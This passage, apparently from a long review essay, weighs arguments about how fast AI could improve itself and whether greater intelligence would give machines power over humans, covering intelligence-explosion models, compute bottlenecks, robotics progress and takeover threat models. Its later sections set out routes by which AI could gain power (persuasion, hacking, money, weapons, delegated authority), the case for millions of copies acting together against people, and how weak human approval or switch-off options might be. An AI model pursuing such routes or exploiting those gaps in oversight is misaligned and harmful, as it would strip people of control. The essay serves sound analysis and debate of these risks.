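One weakness in this account is the claim that only genes carried information between generations before humans. Other animals, such as bumblebees and whales, also learn from one another. If animals could already pass on learning, the human jump needs a further explanation, such as the ability to combine skills without limit. Pope can reply that animal traditions lose improvements too easily for much to build up. That is probably true, but it makes the human jump harder to explain with a single cause, and his argument depends on knowing the cause.

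*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that if humans had improved slowly and steadily for millions of years, people would take this as a sign that AI would do the same, so humans' sudden rise must be some evidence that AI will improve suddenly. This is correct as a starting point, but evidence can lose its force once we know what produced it. A run of ten heads suggests that the next toss will also land heads, until we learn that someone has switched to a different coin. How much the human case still counts therefore depends on how sure we are that Pope has found the main cause of the sudden rise.

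The same response argues that AI systems doing AI research, or making training data for their successors, would closely resemble humans teaching their children, and that the speed-up would not have to be a billionfold to be dangerous. It also cites the researcher Steven Byrnes, who noted that language models could not learn on their own as people do. By default, what a model works out in one conversation does not carry over to the next. Developers can save records and train later models on them, so the loss is far smaller than in animals, but AI may still have the kind of bottleneck that Pope considers absent.

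### Where the comparison holds

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from comparing different things. Evolution and AI development both involve a search process, the minds it produces, and those minds' effects on the world.

| Level | Human evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Search process | Selection for reproduction, without foresight | Training and human choices, aimed at usefulness or at test scores |
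| The mind produced | A brain of limited size, whose learning mostly dies with it | A network that developers can enlarge and copy exactly |
| Effects | Culture, technology and power over other species | A growing share of skilled work, with further effects unknown |

Evolution and AI development differ most in how they search. Christiano's argument is about this difference, and it is a good reason not to forecast AI progress directly from the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Also, unlike apes, who had no example of science to follow, AI developers can look to humans to see what is possible.

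The differences between human and machine minds mostly favor rapid progress in AI, because developers with enough hardware can enlarge and copy a network. AI could therefore advance rapidly in ways humans never could, even if the jump that occurred in human evolution does not recur.

Evolution may be most informative about the effects of greater ability. Brains grew for a long time before tools became complex, and humans did not gain much power over the rest of the planet until later still. Underlying ability and its consequences changed at very different rates. Christiano could be right that AI's abilities will improve smoothly, and some of the consequences could still arrive suddenly.

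### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

AI's record so far shows the same split. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in 2021, one piece of evidence was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text. Astral Codex Ten reports that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on this measure. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that researchers couldn't predict from the trend what the models would be able to do. They couldn't tell from a model's perplexity score that it would be useful when a model with a slightly worse score was a toy.

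A small improvement in how reliably a system performs each step of a long job can turn it from useless to reliable at the whole job. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Mathematical discoveries are an extreme case, since a conjecture stays open until someone settles it. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026 was a sudden event, but the ability behind it may have developed gradually.

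Yudkowsky complained that one can always find some smooth curve after the fact. Christiano offered to make gradualist predictions about any measure Yudkowsky cared about, including jobs and revenue. They eventually found a question they disagreed on. Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by about 2025. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, one short of gold, and in 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35, enough for gold. The result favours Yudkowsky on timing, but a near miss followed by gold a year later looks more like the gradual progress Christiano expected.

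Progress on broader measures has also been fairly smooth. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the Remote Labor Index, the test of paid freelance projects, the best score doubled about every three and a half months between October 2025 and July 2026, and about every three months from July to November. That is close to steady exponential growth, though three scores are too few to establish a trend.

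The same progress can look sudden to an employer who tries each new version, because Claude Fable 5.2 did acceptable work on more than twice as many projects as the version before it. How abrupt progress seems depends on how often people measure it and whether they compare ratios or count finished jobs.

So far, AI has had no long, chimpanzee-like period of being useless at science and engineering before a sudden rise. Systems that fall short of professionals on most freelance projects are already solving famous problems and doing paid work. This is roughly what Christiano expected, and it counts against the idea that AI would be of little use until someone found a missing ingredient. It counts less against a later jump because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, Yudkowsky also expects steady growth until the jump, so the two views predict much the same record until then.

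Ngo notes that Christiano's "slow" takeoff is also much faster than most people outside this debate expect. In just over a year, the best agents went from failing nearly every freelance project to completing about two in five. Governments and companies that need several years to change their rules would have had little time to react, even though progress was smooth.

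## How fast machines could improve machines and change the economy

People have done most of the research behind AI so far. If machines took over that research, each better machine would also be a better researcher, and progress could speed up. The size of the speed-up would depend on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and whether the work runs short of something machines can't supply, such as computer chips. Past changes in the growth rate of the world economy give a rough sense of scale.

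### Earlier changes of pace

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson treats two million years of economic history as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. The figures below come from the version he preferred in his 2000 revision.

| Growth mode | Became dominant | Doubling time of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years |
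| Farming | about 4900 BCE | 909 years |
| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the last. The date for industry looks strange because the transition to it is very gradual in the model. Farming displaced foraging fairly quickly because they competed for land and labour, while farming and industry complemented each other. In 2000 the economy was still in transition from farming to industry, doubling about every 15 years.

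Hanson then asked what another transition of similar size would do. The earlier transitions sped up growth by between about 140 and 250 times, and a similar speed-up would shorten the doubling time from 6.3 years to between one and two and a half weeks. Within six years of the change becoming noticeable, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. Hanson called this "fantastic", but noted that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have sounded fantastic too.

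That is a lot to conclude from very little data. Hanson had 54 data points, and only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BCE. Most of the output figures are population figures that the economist Brad De Long converted by assuming that income per person barely changed for most of history. In a comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modelled the same history wrote that, with data this bad, we may learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from "hand-wavy verbal debate".

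The model also has a mixed record as a forecaster. Using only data up to 1900, a simpler version predicted that the economy would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. It grew 37-fold. Some of Hanson's calculations put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, which had already passed. Growth has also not moved towards a 6.3-year doubling time. According to Open Philanthropy, the latest doubling of world output took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

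Growth may also have accelerated continuously, without distinct modes. A bigger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which make the economy bigger still. A curve that models this feedback reaches infinity on a definite date. Hanson mentions a notorious example from 1960, in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and got the date Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is about 8 billion.

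The curve failed because people stopped having more children as they became richer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that an economy doubling much faster than every 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, but that this limit might not apply if machine intelligence could replace human labour. Factories can build computers much faster than people can raise children. The long-run record shows that growth can change enormously and suggests one reason machines might change it again, but it gives little indication of when.

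### Good's intelligence explosion

Good thought that once machines could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that machines can improve machines through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, without any one program rewriting its own code. Each cycle's results must add to the capacity for the next, and using more AI in research does not prove that this is happening.

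An intelligence explosion is not certain, because researchers find the easy ideas first. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a simple example. An automated researcher writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of computers. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases. Progress keeps a constant pace only if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because each doubling also doubles the number of researchers.

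The same idea fits in one formula. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a given set of computers. If AI does all the research, then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*ᵈ

The constant *c* sets the initial speed. The exponent *d* is the gain from more research effort minus the growing difficulty of new ideas. Whenever *A* doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2ᵈ, so the next doubling takes 1/2ᵈ times as long as the last.

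If the first doubling takes 12 months and *d* = 1, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all of them fall within 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24). If *d* = −1, each takes twice as long as the one before, so the next two take 24 and 48 months. Five doublings, which make the software 32 times as good, take about 23 months in the first case and 31 years in the second.

Taken literally, *d* = 1 also implies infinitely good software at the end of the second year. Accepting that result would repeat von Foerster's mistake, because something the formula leaves out, such as the physical limits of the hardware, would slow progress before then. People mainly disagree about how many doublings would come before that slowdown.

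### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate a related number, *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, or equivalently if *d* is above 0. If twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, then *d* = 1 − 1/*r*.

| *r* | *d* | Length of the first three doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
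| 0.5 | −1 | 12, 24, 48 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 12, 16, 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

If *d* were 1, new ideas would never become harder to find, but no finite *r* gives that value. The 24-month case is therefore extreme, and a more plausible explosion would start more slowly.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from several fields. The most relevant was image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI had found a value of about 1.4, with a likely range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a method for solving planning problems. These figures count only gains in efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raised them to roughly 1 to 4 to allow for improvements that let AI do new things. They then lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power had grown throughout the period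 and may have caused some of the gains they were crediting to researchers.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) of Epoch AI think both the data and the model are less reliable than most people realise. When they used published papers to measure research effort, their central estimate for language models was above 1. But papers on language miss a lot of relevant work. Residual connections, for example, are an important part of today's language models but came from computer vision research.

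Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Software improved at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, while computing power grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, *r* is about 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or 0.96. If computing power then stopped growing, only the remaining third of research effort could increase. On that assumption, they divide all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1.

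*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the feedback is now, rather than estimating *r* for an imagined future. It measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% better software, so for progress to accelerate without more people or computers, each point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate, based on engineers' reports, is that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared.

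By this calculation, AI was already speeding up its own development in September 2026, but too weakly for the acceleration to sustain itself. The productivity gains in the reports behind the 9% vary widely, from 1.4–2 times in a survey of technical workers to about 4 times in one of Anthropic's own reports. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the effect has been getting stronger. We can't tell confidently from these estimates whether *d* is positive, and a moderate error in any of them would change the answer.

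### Choosing experiments well

AI companies spend most of their research computing power on experiments, so a researcher who chooses experiments well can achieve more with the same hardware. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip.

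Twenty-four human experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, also attempted the problems. They worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the experts, reaching the same scores in less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for a human, including salary. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

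The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly than the speed at which they reached good answers. Measured against the experts' scores, quality doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models also did too little to check whether gains were due to luck. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

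Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. Most of the efficient ones combined known methods. This is a less serious weakness than it sounds, because the experts didn't invent anything either. On problems of this size, skilled people also mostly combine and adjust what they already know.

Every problem came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two earlier models fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

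The test also left out the choice of what to work on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches. However, this comparison rewards resemblance to human work, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a failure.

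Cunningham and colleagues' 9% does not include the feedback from choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that each additional point on the capabilities index now makes the computing power used for experiments about 15% more productive. If AI directed all of a lab's experiments and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still received a third of the money, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable of those assumptions.

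Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress. In the model, the chance that better research judgement alone would produce ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, which assume that a trend less than a year old will continue and will hold for research thousands of times larger.

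### Why self-improvement might not explode

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was implausible. His main reason, similar to Vinding's, was that people owe most of their ability to their tools, books and institutions, so a machine could not become vastly more capable just by redesigning its own "brain".

Chollet also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist. Science, for example, produces instruments and mathematics that make further science easier, and the number of scientists has grown enormously. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous fifty years.

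The first point has the same weakness as Vinding's, since it applies to a lone machine and not to thousands of copies that share human knowledge. The example of physics is harder to dismiss, because it is good evidence that ideas become harder to find. But an improvement in AI software can immediately increase the number or quality of automated researchers, while a discovery in physics doesn't quickly produce more physicists. The feedback should therefore be stronger than it was in physics, though it may still not be strong enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

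The philosopher David Thorstad argues in more detail in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not given strong enough evidence for it. One of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping it going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

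The same example can also support the case for an explosion. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of *r* between 5 and 7 for computer hardware, although they suspect these are too high because factories also learned from experience. If chips had been able to do their own research, returns like these would have been more than enough for progress to accelerate. Thorstad is right that research gets harder, but this prevents an explosion only if the difficulty grows faster than the research effort.

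His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. A process with several necessary parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Suppose two steps in training a model each account for half the cost. If AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test and then stalls on the rest. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

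### Running out of chips or time

The most important bottleneck may be computing power for experiments. Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which two inputs can only partly replace each other:

research output = (½*L*ᵖ + ½*K*ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

Here *L* is the amount of thinking and *K* the computing power for experiments, both set to 1 at the start, and *p* describes how easily one replaces the other. If *p* is negative, *L*ᵖ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so even unlimited thinking has a limited effect. With *p* = −0.2 and *K* unchanged, output can never exceed 2⁵, or 32, times its starting level. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* derives a similar ceiling, about 30, from the same value of *p*. With *p* = −1, the ceiling is twice the starting level.

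Nobody has a reliable estimate of *p* for AI research. Those two ceilings differ greatly, because research at thirty times the normal pace would fit a year's progress into about twelve days. Research can therefore still speed up a great deal even if a ceiling prevents it from accelerating endlessly.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also put far more effort into planning each experiment and stopping bad ones early, which is roughly the skill that TasteVal measures.

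These methods may work less well than expected. Small experiments could become less informative as the best models grow, and past researchers may have found easy improvements mainly because each new generation of hardware made new ones possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured improvement in software came from better data and from a few methods that help mostly at large scale. If so, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would lose some of what has driven progress until now.

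Time is a separate limit. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many excellent researchers could not achieve infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that the difficulty of dividing up research and combining the results could delay an explosion even with millions of automated researchers. Training a new model can also take months. Better software can shorten training, but a lab that uses the efficiency gains to train larger models will wait just as long as before.

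### A large change and a fast one

Arguments about takeoff often conflate two claims, that AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did and that the change will happen faster than people can respond. Either claim could be true without the other.

The economy could grow much faster without an intelligence explosion. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, consider such an explosion implausible. But they expect the economy to double every year or two, according to the description of their interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. That is around ten to twenty times as fast as its latest doubling. If AI can replace most human labour, ordinary investment in more machines could be enough to produce this growth.

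Slow adoption is the main objection to this claim in the near term. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Some people expect AI to spread like a normal technology, partly because companies have to reorganise their work and regulators have to approve new products. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks while most of the constraints on software work stay in place.

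An AI company faces few of these delays when it uses its own models for research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve AI software from the broad abilities that raise economic output. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate while the economy barely changed. Executives' experience is thus good evidence about how soon AI will transform the economy but weak evidence about how fast AI is improving inside the labs.

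Whether AI improves faster than people can respond depends on the initial speed as well as on *d*. Eth and Davidson work out a case that starts with systems that can already do all AI research. In it, *r* is 0.7, so progress slows from the start, but the first doubling takes only a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as good in less than a year. Few legislatures could pass a law in that time. If the first doubling instead took ten years, people would have a long time to prepare, even if progress then accelerated.

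People would also have trouble seeing the change. Eth and Davidson note that many proposals for governing AI rely on keeping track of chips, and the chips would stay the same if all the improvement came from software. Economic statistics would be little help if the new abilities had not yet left the lab. The most useful warning would come from how labs divide their research spending between human researchers, experiments and AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues looked for public data on the share spent running these AI systems and found none.

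## Whether greater intelligence would give machines power over humans

Intelligence differs from power, which is the ability to bring about an outcome even when others try to prevent it. Machines that outperformed every human researcher would still control nothing until their ideas took effect through people, money, software or machinery. Comparing humans with gorillas can obscure this difference, because humans have more of both intelligence and power.

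*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates them in a schematic expression:

effective power = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

Here *c* is cognitive ability, *a* is autonomy, *r* is access to resources, *d* is the authority people have delegated, *k* is coordination with other systems, and *η* stands for the surrounding institutions and safeguards. The paper leaves *F* unspecified, so the expression can't produce a number, but it shows that cognitive ability is only one input. A mediocre program that runs an electrical grid has much more power than a brilliant one whose answers nobody reads.

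### How ability could become power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists several "cognitive superpowers" that a machine could use to gain power, including improving AI itself, making money, manipulating people, hacking and developing weapons. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarises them in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. People could also simply hand authority to machines.

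| Route | How ability would help | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Producing better AI and other new technology | Computers, laboratories and time for experiments |
| Persuasion | Fitting arguments and offers to each listener | Contact with people who have something to give |
| Money | Trading, inventing and doing paid work | Control over how the earnings are spent |
| Hacking | Finding flaws before defenders fix them | A connection to the target |
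| Weapons | Designing cheaper or more destructive arms | Materials, factories and a way to use the arms |
| Delegated authority | Getting results that lead people to delegate more | People willing to delegate |

Success on one route can help with the others, since money buys computing power and computing power speeds up research. None of these routes requires the machine to have a body. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about them, and just as much about AIs in the same position.

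Delegation is the least dramatic way for machines to gain power and may be the easiest. A company that gets good advice from a program may let it act on that advice itself, because checking every decision takes time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that human approval offers little protection if the person approving lacks the time or knowledge to refuse. An organisation can also keep the legal right to switch a system off but have no other way to run its services.

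### One system far ahead

Bostrom's main concern is that one system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Whether this could happen depends largely on how fast AI is improving. Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart. If AI software doubles in quality once a year, the leader's software is always about 19% better than its rival's (2¹ᐟ⁴ ≈ 1.19). If it doubles once a month, the leader's is eight times as good (2³ = 8). The leader could then use its system to widen the gap or hold rivals back, until nobody could oppose it.

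The United States had a technological monopoly of this kind for four years after 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and a war with the Soviet Union would have been terrible even for the winner. Bostrom replies that a machine might have fewer reasons to hold back than a human government. It might have no internal factions to satisfy, and more control might always serve its goals.

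A leader also has to stay ahead while rivals hire its staff, steal its software or copy its methods. The gap between the best public models is currently small. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks AI systems by how well they control robots, and in November models from Anthropic and OpenAI took first place within eight days of each other. Public releases reveal little about what labs have not released, but a decisive lead seems unlikely unless progress becomes much faster.

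### Human-level systems in large numbers

Karnofsky argues that machines could defeat humanity without being smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trained it could run a great many copies with the same amount of computing power.

Suppose training takes 10²⁷ operations, and the model needs 2 × 10¹² operations to produce one word-piece (a short word or part of a longer one). If each copy produces 10 word-pieces a second, it uses 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

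number of copies = 10²⁷ / (2 × 10¹³ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.6 million

The computing used for training could therefore run about 1.6 million copies for a year. All of these inputs are assumptions, and changing any of them would change the answer in proportion. If each word-piece took ten times as many operations, for example, there would be 160,000 copies. Each copy would run around the clock, working 8,760 hours a year compared with roughly 1,800 for a full-time employee, so 1.6 million copies would work as many hours as about 7.8 million people.

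Karnofsky himself assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ a second to run each copy, so the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. He compares this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. His figure is about 200 times the 1.6 million above, which matters for his argument because 1.6 million copies would be like one very large company, while 300 million would be like a large country. Karnofsky expects the number to keep growing in any case, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

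The calculation doesn't show whether the copies would act together against people. Karnofsky deliberately assumes that they would, and asks only whether they could win. He accepts that people could make things harder for the machines by switching off the servers, but doubts that this would be enough once AI was running much of the economy. He also expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

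Grace points out that AI systems usually do not receive wages. If a program earns a fortune for a bank, the bank keeps the money. The program's work also adds to knowledge and technology that everyone can buy, so it doesn't build up a private stock of inventions. Grace adds that AI might do only a small share of the world's thinking for decades, which would give people long experience of dealing with its attempts to gain power.

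Ownership is a real obstacle, but a weaker one if owners let machines decide how to spend the money. The owner of an AI-managed fund could be rich on paper but have little idea what the fund is doing. The time people would have to learn depends on how quickly companies buy computers and put AI to work. The copies calculation suggests that a single company could add a workforce of millions within a year.

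### Clever people and large companies

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a magic substance that can achieve any goal. The cleverest people do not rule the world. Grace cites evidence that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than their voters. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and a machine might have none of them.

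One reply is that humans are too similar for comparisons among them to tell us much. Grace doubts this, because the gap between the best and worst human chess players is large compared with the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. I think a better reply would start from what a clever person lacks.

 

A human genius has only one body and one working life, and can't make a million copies of themselves. Unlike geniuses, machines might outnumber or outwork everyone else.

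Grace's most useful example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. It took around a hundred thousand people several years. The brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it but did not drastically shorten it, and a machine somewhat cleverer than him would not have done so either. This is a good argument against expecting one slightly superhuman system to take over the world by itself, but a much weaker one against expecting a hundred thousand such systems to do so together.

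Corporations are already large groups of capable minds, and Grace uses them to argue that the case for AI risk proves too much. Most of the argument still seems to work if we replace "AI system" with "corporation", yet few people expect corporations to end civilisation. Anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous has to point to differences between the two, such as the speed of machines.

The English East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India, with an army of around 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century, most of them Indian. The company's staff were no more intelligent than the people they ruled, but they had money, organisation and local allies. The British state gradually brought the company under control and took over its territories in 1858. Corporations have stayed within limits largely because governments are stronger, and governments could restrain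 machines in the same way only while they remained stronger than the machines.

### The limits of prediction

Some things are hard to predict however clever the predictor is. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. A machine that measured today's weather 1,000 times as accurately could forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because its errors would need about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000) to grow as large. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days. The real gains would probably be smaller, because very small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones.

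If societies, like the weather, cannot be predicted far ahead, a superintelligence could not plan the conquest of the world years in advance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

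Gaining power does not always require long-range forecasts, though. A general can win a war by reacting faster and making fewer mistakes than the enemy, without knowing what the war will look like in a year. Grace also thinks machines have plenty of room to outperform people in competitive tasks, because they only have to beat an opponent. Limits on prediction are therefore a stronger objection to scenarios that depend on elaborate secret plans than to those in which a machine watches what happens and adjusts.

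### Mines, power plants and chip factories

Richards and colleagues argue that AI could not do without people, because people supply its electricity, chips and raw materials. Before machines could manage alone, they would need to automate at least the following:

- mining and refining metals and other materials
- building and maintaining power plants
- making chips, along with the specialised equipment that chip factories use
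- building and repairing data centres and laying internet cables
- shipping everything between these places
- making and repairing the robots that do the work

Richards and colleagues name most of these steps, and the steps they name imply the equipment and robots. They think each major step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene, and they expect the process to be slow because robotics was progressing far more slowly than AI and, in their view, probably always would.

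That last claim now looks doubtful, because general-purpose language models have started to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across the models' 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

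Results on physical robots are mixed too. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind announced a new robot model, which it tested on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%. At that rate, one attempt in 25 fails, and someone has to deal with it. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took.

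Models are improving quickly at harder tasks on real robots, but they still fail often. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF gave models 16 tasks on a two-armed robot and repeated each task 30 times. Average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground reports that the best language model fully finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in another test, and that each success costs about $115 and takes about 30 minutes.

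Playground measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores an older one. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. If the recent pace lasted another year, the best model would finish about nine in ten of those hardest tasks, compared with about a quarter at the earlier pace. Playground suspects that labs have begun training their models specifically to control robots. If so, some of the recent jump may be a one-time gain.

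The designer of a set of challenges for humanoid robots also "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple hands, he says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He had expected tasks such as inserting a key to require a sense of touch, but robots learned them from enough video demonstrations.

None of this comes close to running a chip factory without people. Richards and colleagues are right that AI depends on human industry as of December 2026, but the slow progress of robotics is no longer a good reason to expect that dependence to last many decades.

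The weaker side also does not gain control just because the stronger side depends on it. The East India Company needed Indian soldiers and taxpayers throughout its rule, and people need cattle and chickens for much of their food. Those who need others have a reason to keep them alive and working, but can still control them. Workers gain power from being needed only if they can refuse to work and others will not replace them. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that machines could manipulate people into building power plants, and suggest teaching people to recognise manipulation. But machines might not have to deceive anyone, because companies already pay people to build power plants and data centres for AI.

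### Power that people can withhold

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable but deny that capability automatically brings power. People decide which systems can spend money, operate equipment or act without approval. They can give each system only the access it needs, monitor what it does and build in automatic stops. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to have good reasons to use these controls, since a system that nobody can control is usually a poor product. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences.

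Grace makes two points that support this view. First, people have a reason not to use an AI system whose behaviour they cannot predict, even if it performs well. Second, machines should be compared with people who use machines, because a person with a good AI tool may be nearly as capable as an AI acting alone. Letting the machine act alone would then offer only a small advantage in large, important decisions, where a short delay for human judgement does little harm.

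This argument fails unless caution is widespread. In July 2025, xAI updated its chatbot Grok, which then praised Hitler in public posts. The company withdrew Grok but soon restored it, and people kept asking it about the news. Hospitals and banks may be more careful, but a careless company can still give an AI a lot of access. According to *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on MIT's website, AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot connected to the internet, although they are still slow and less reliable than conventional robot software.

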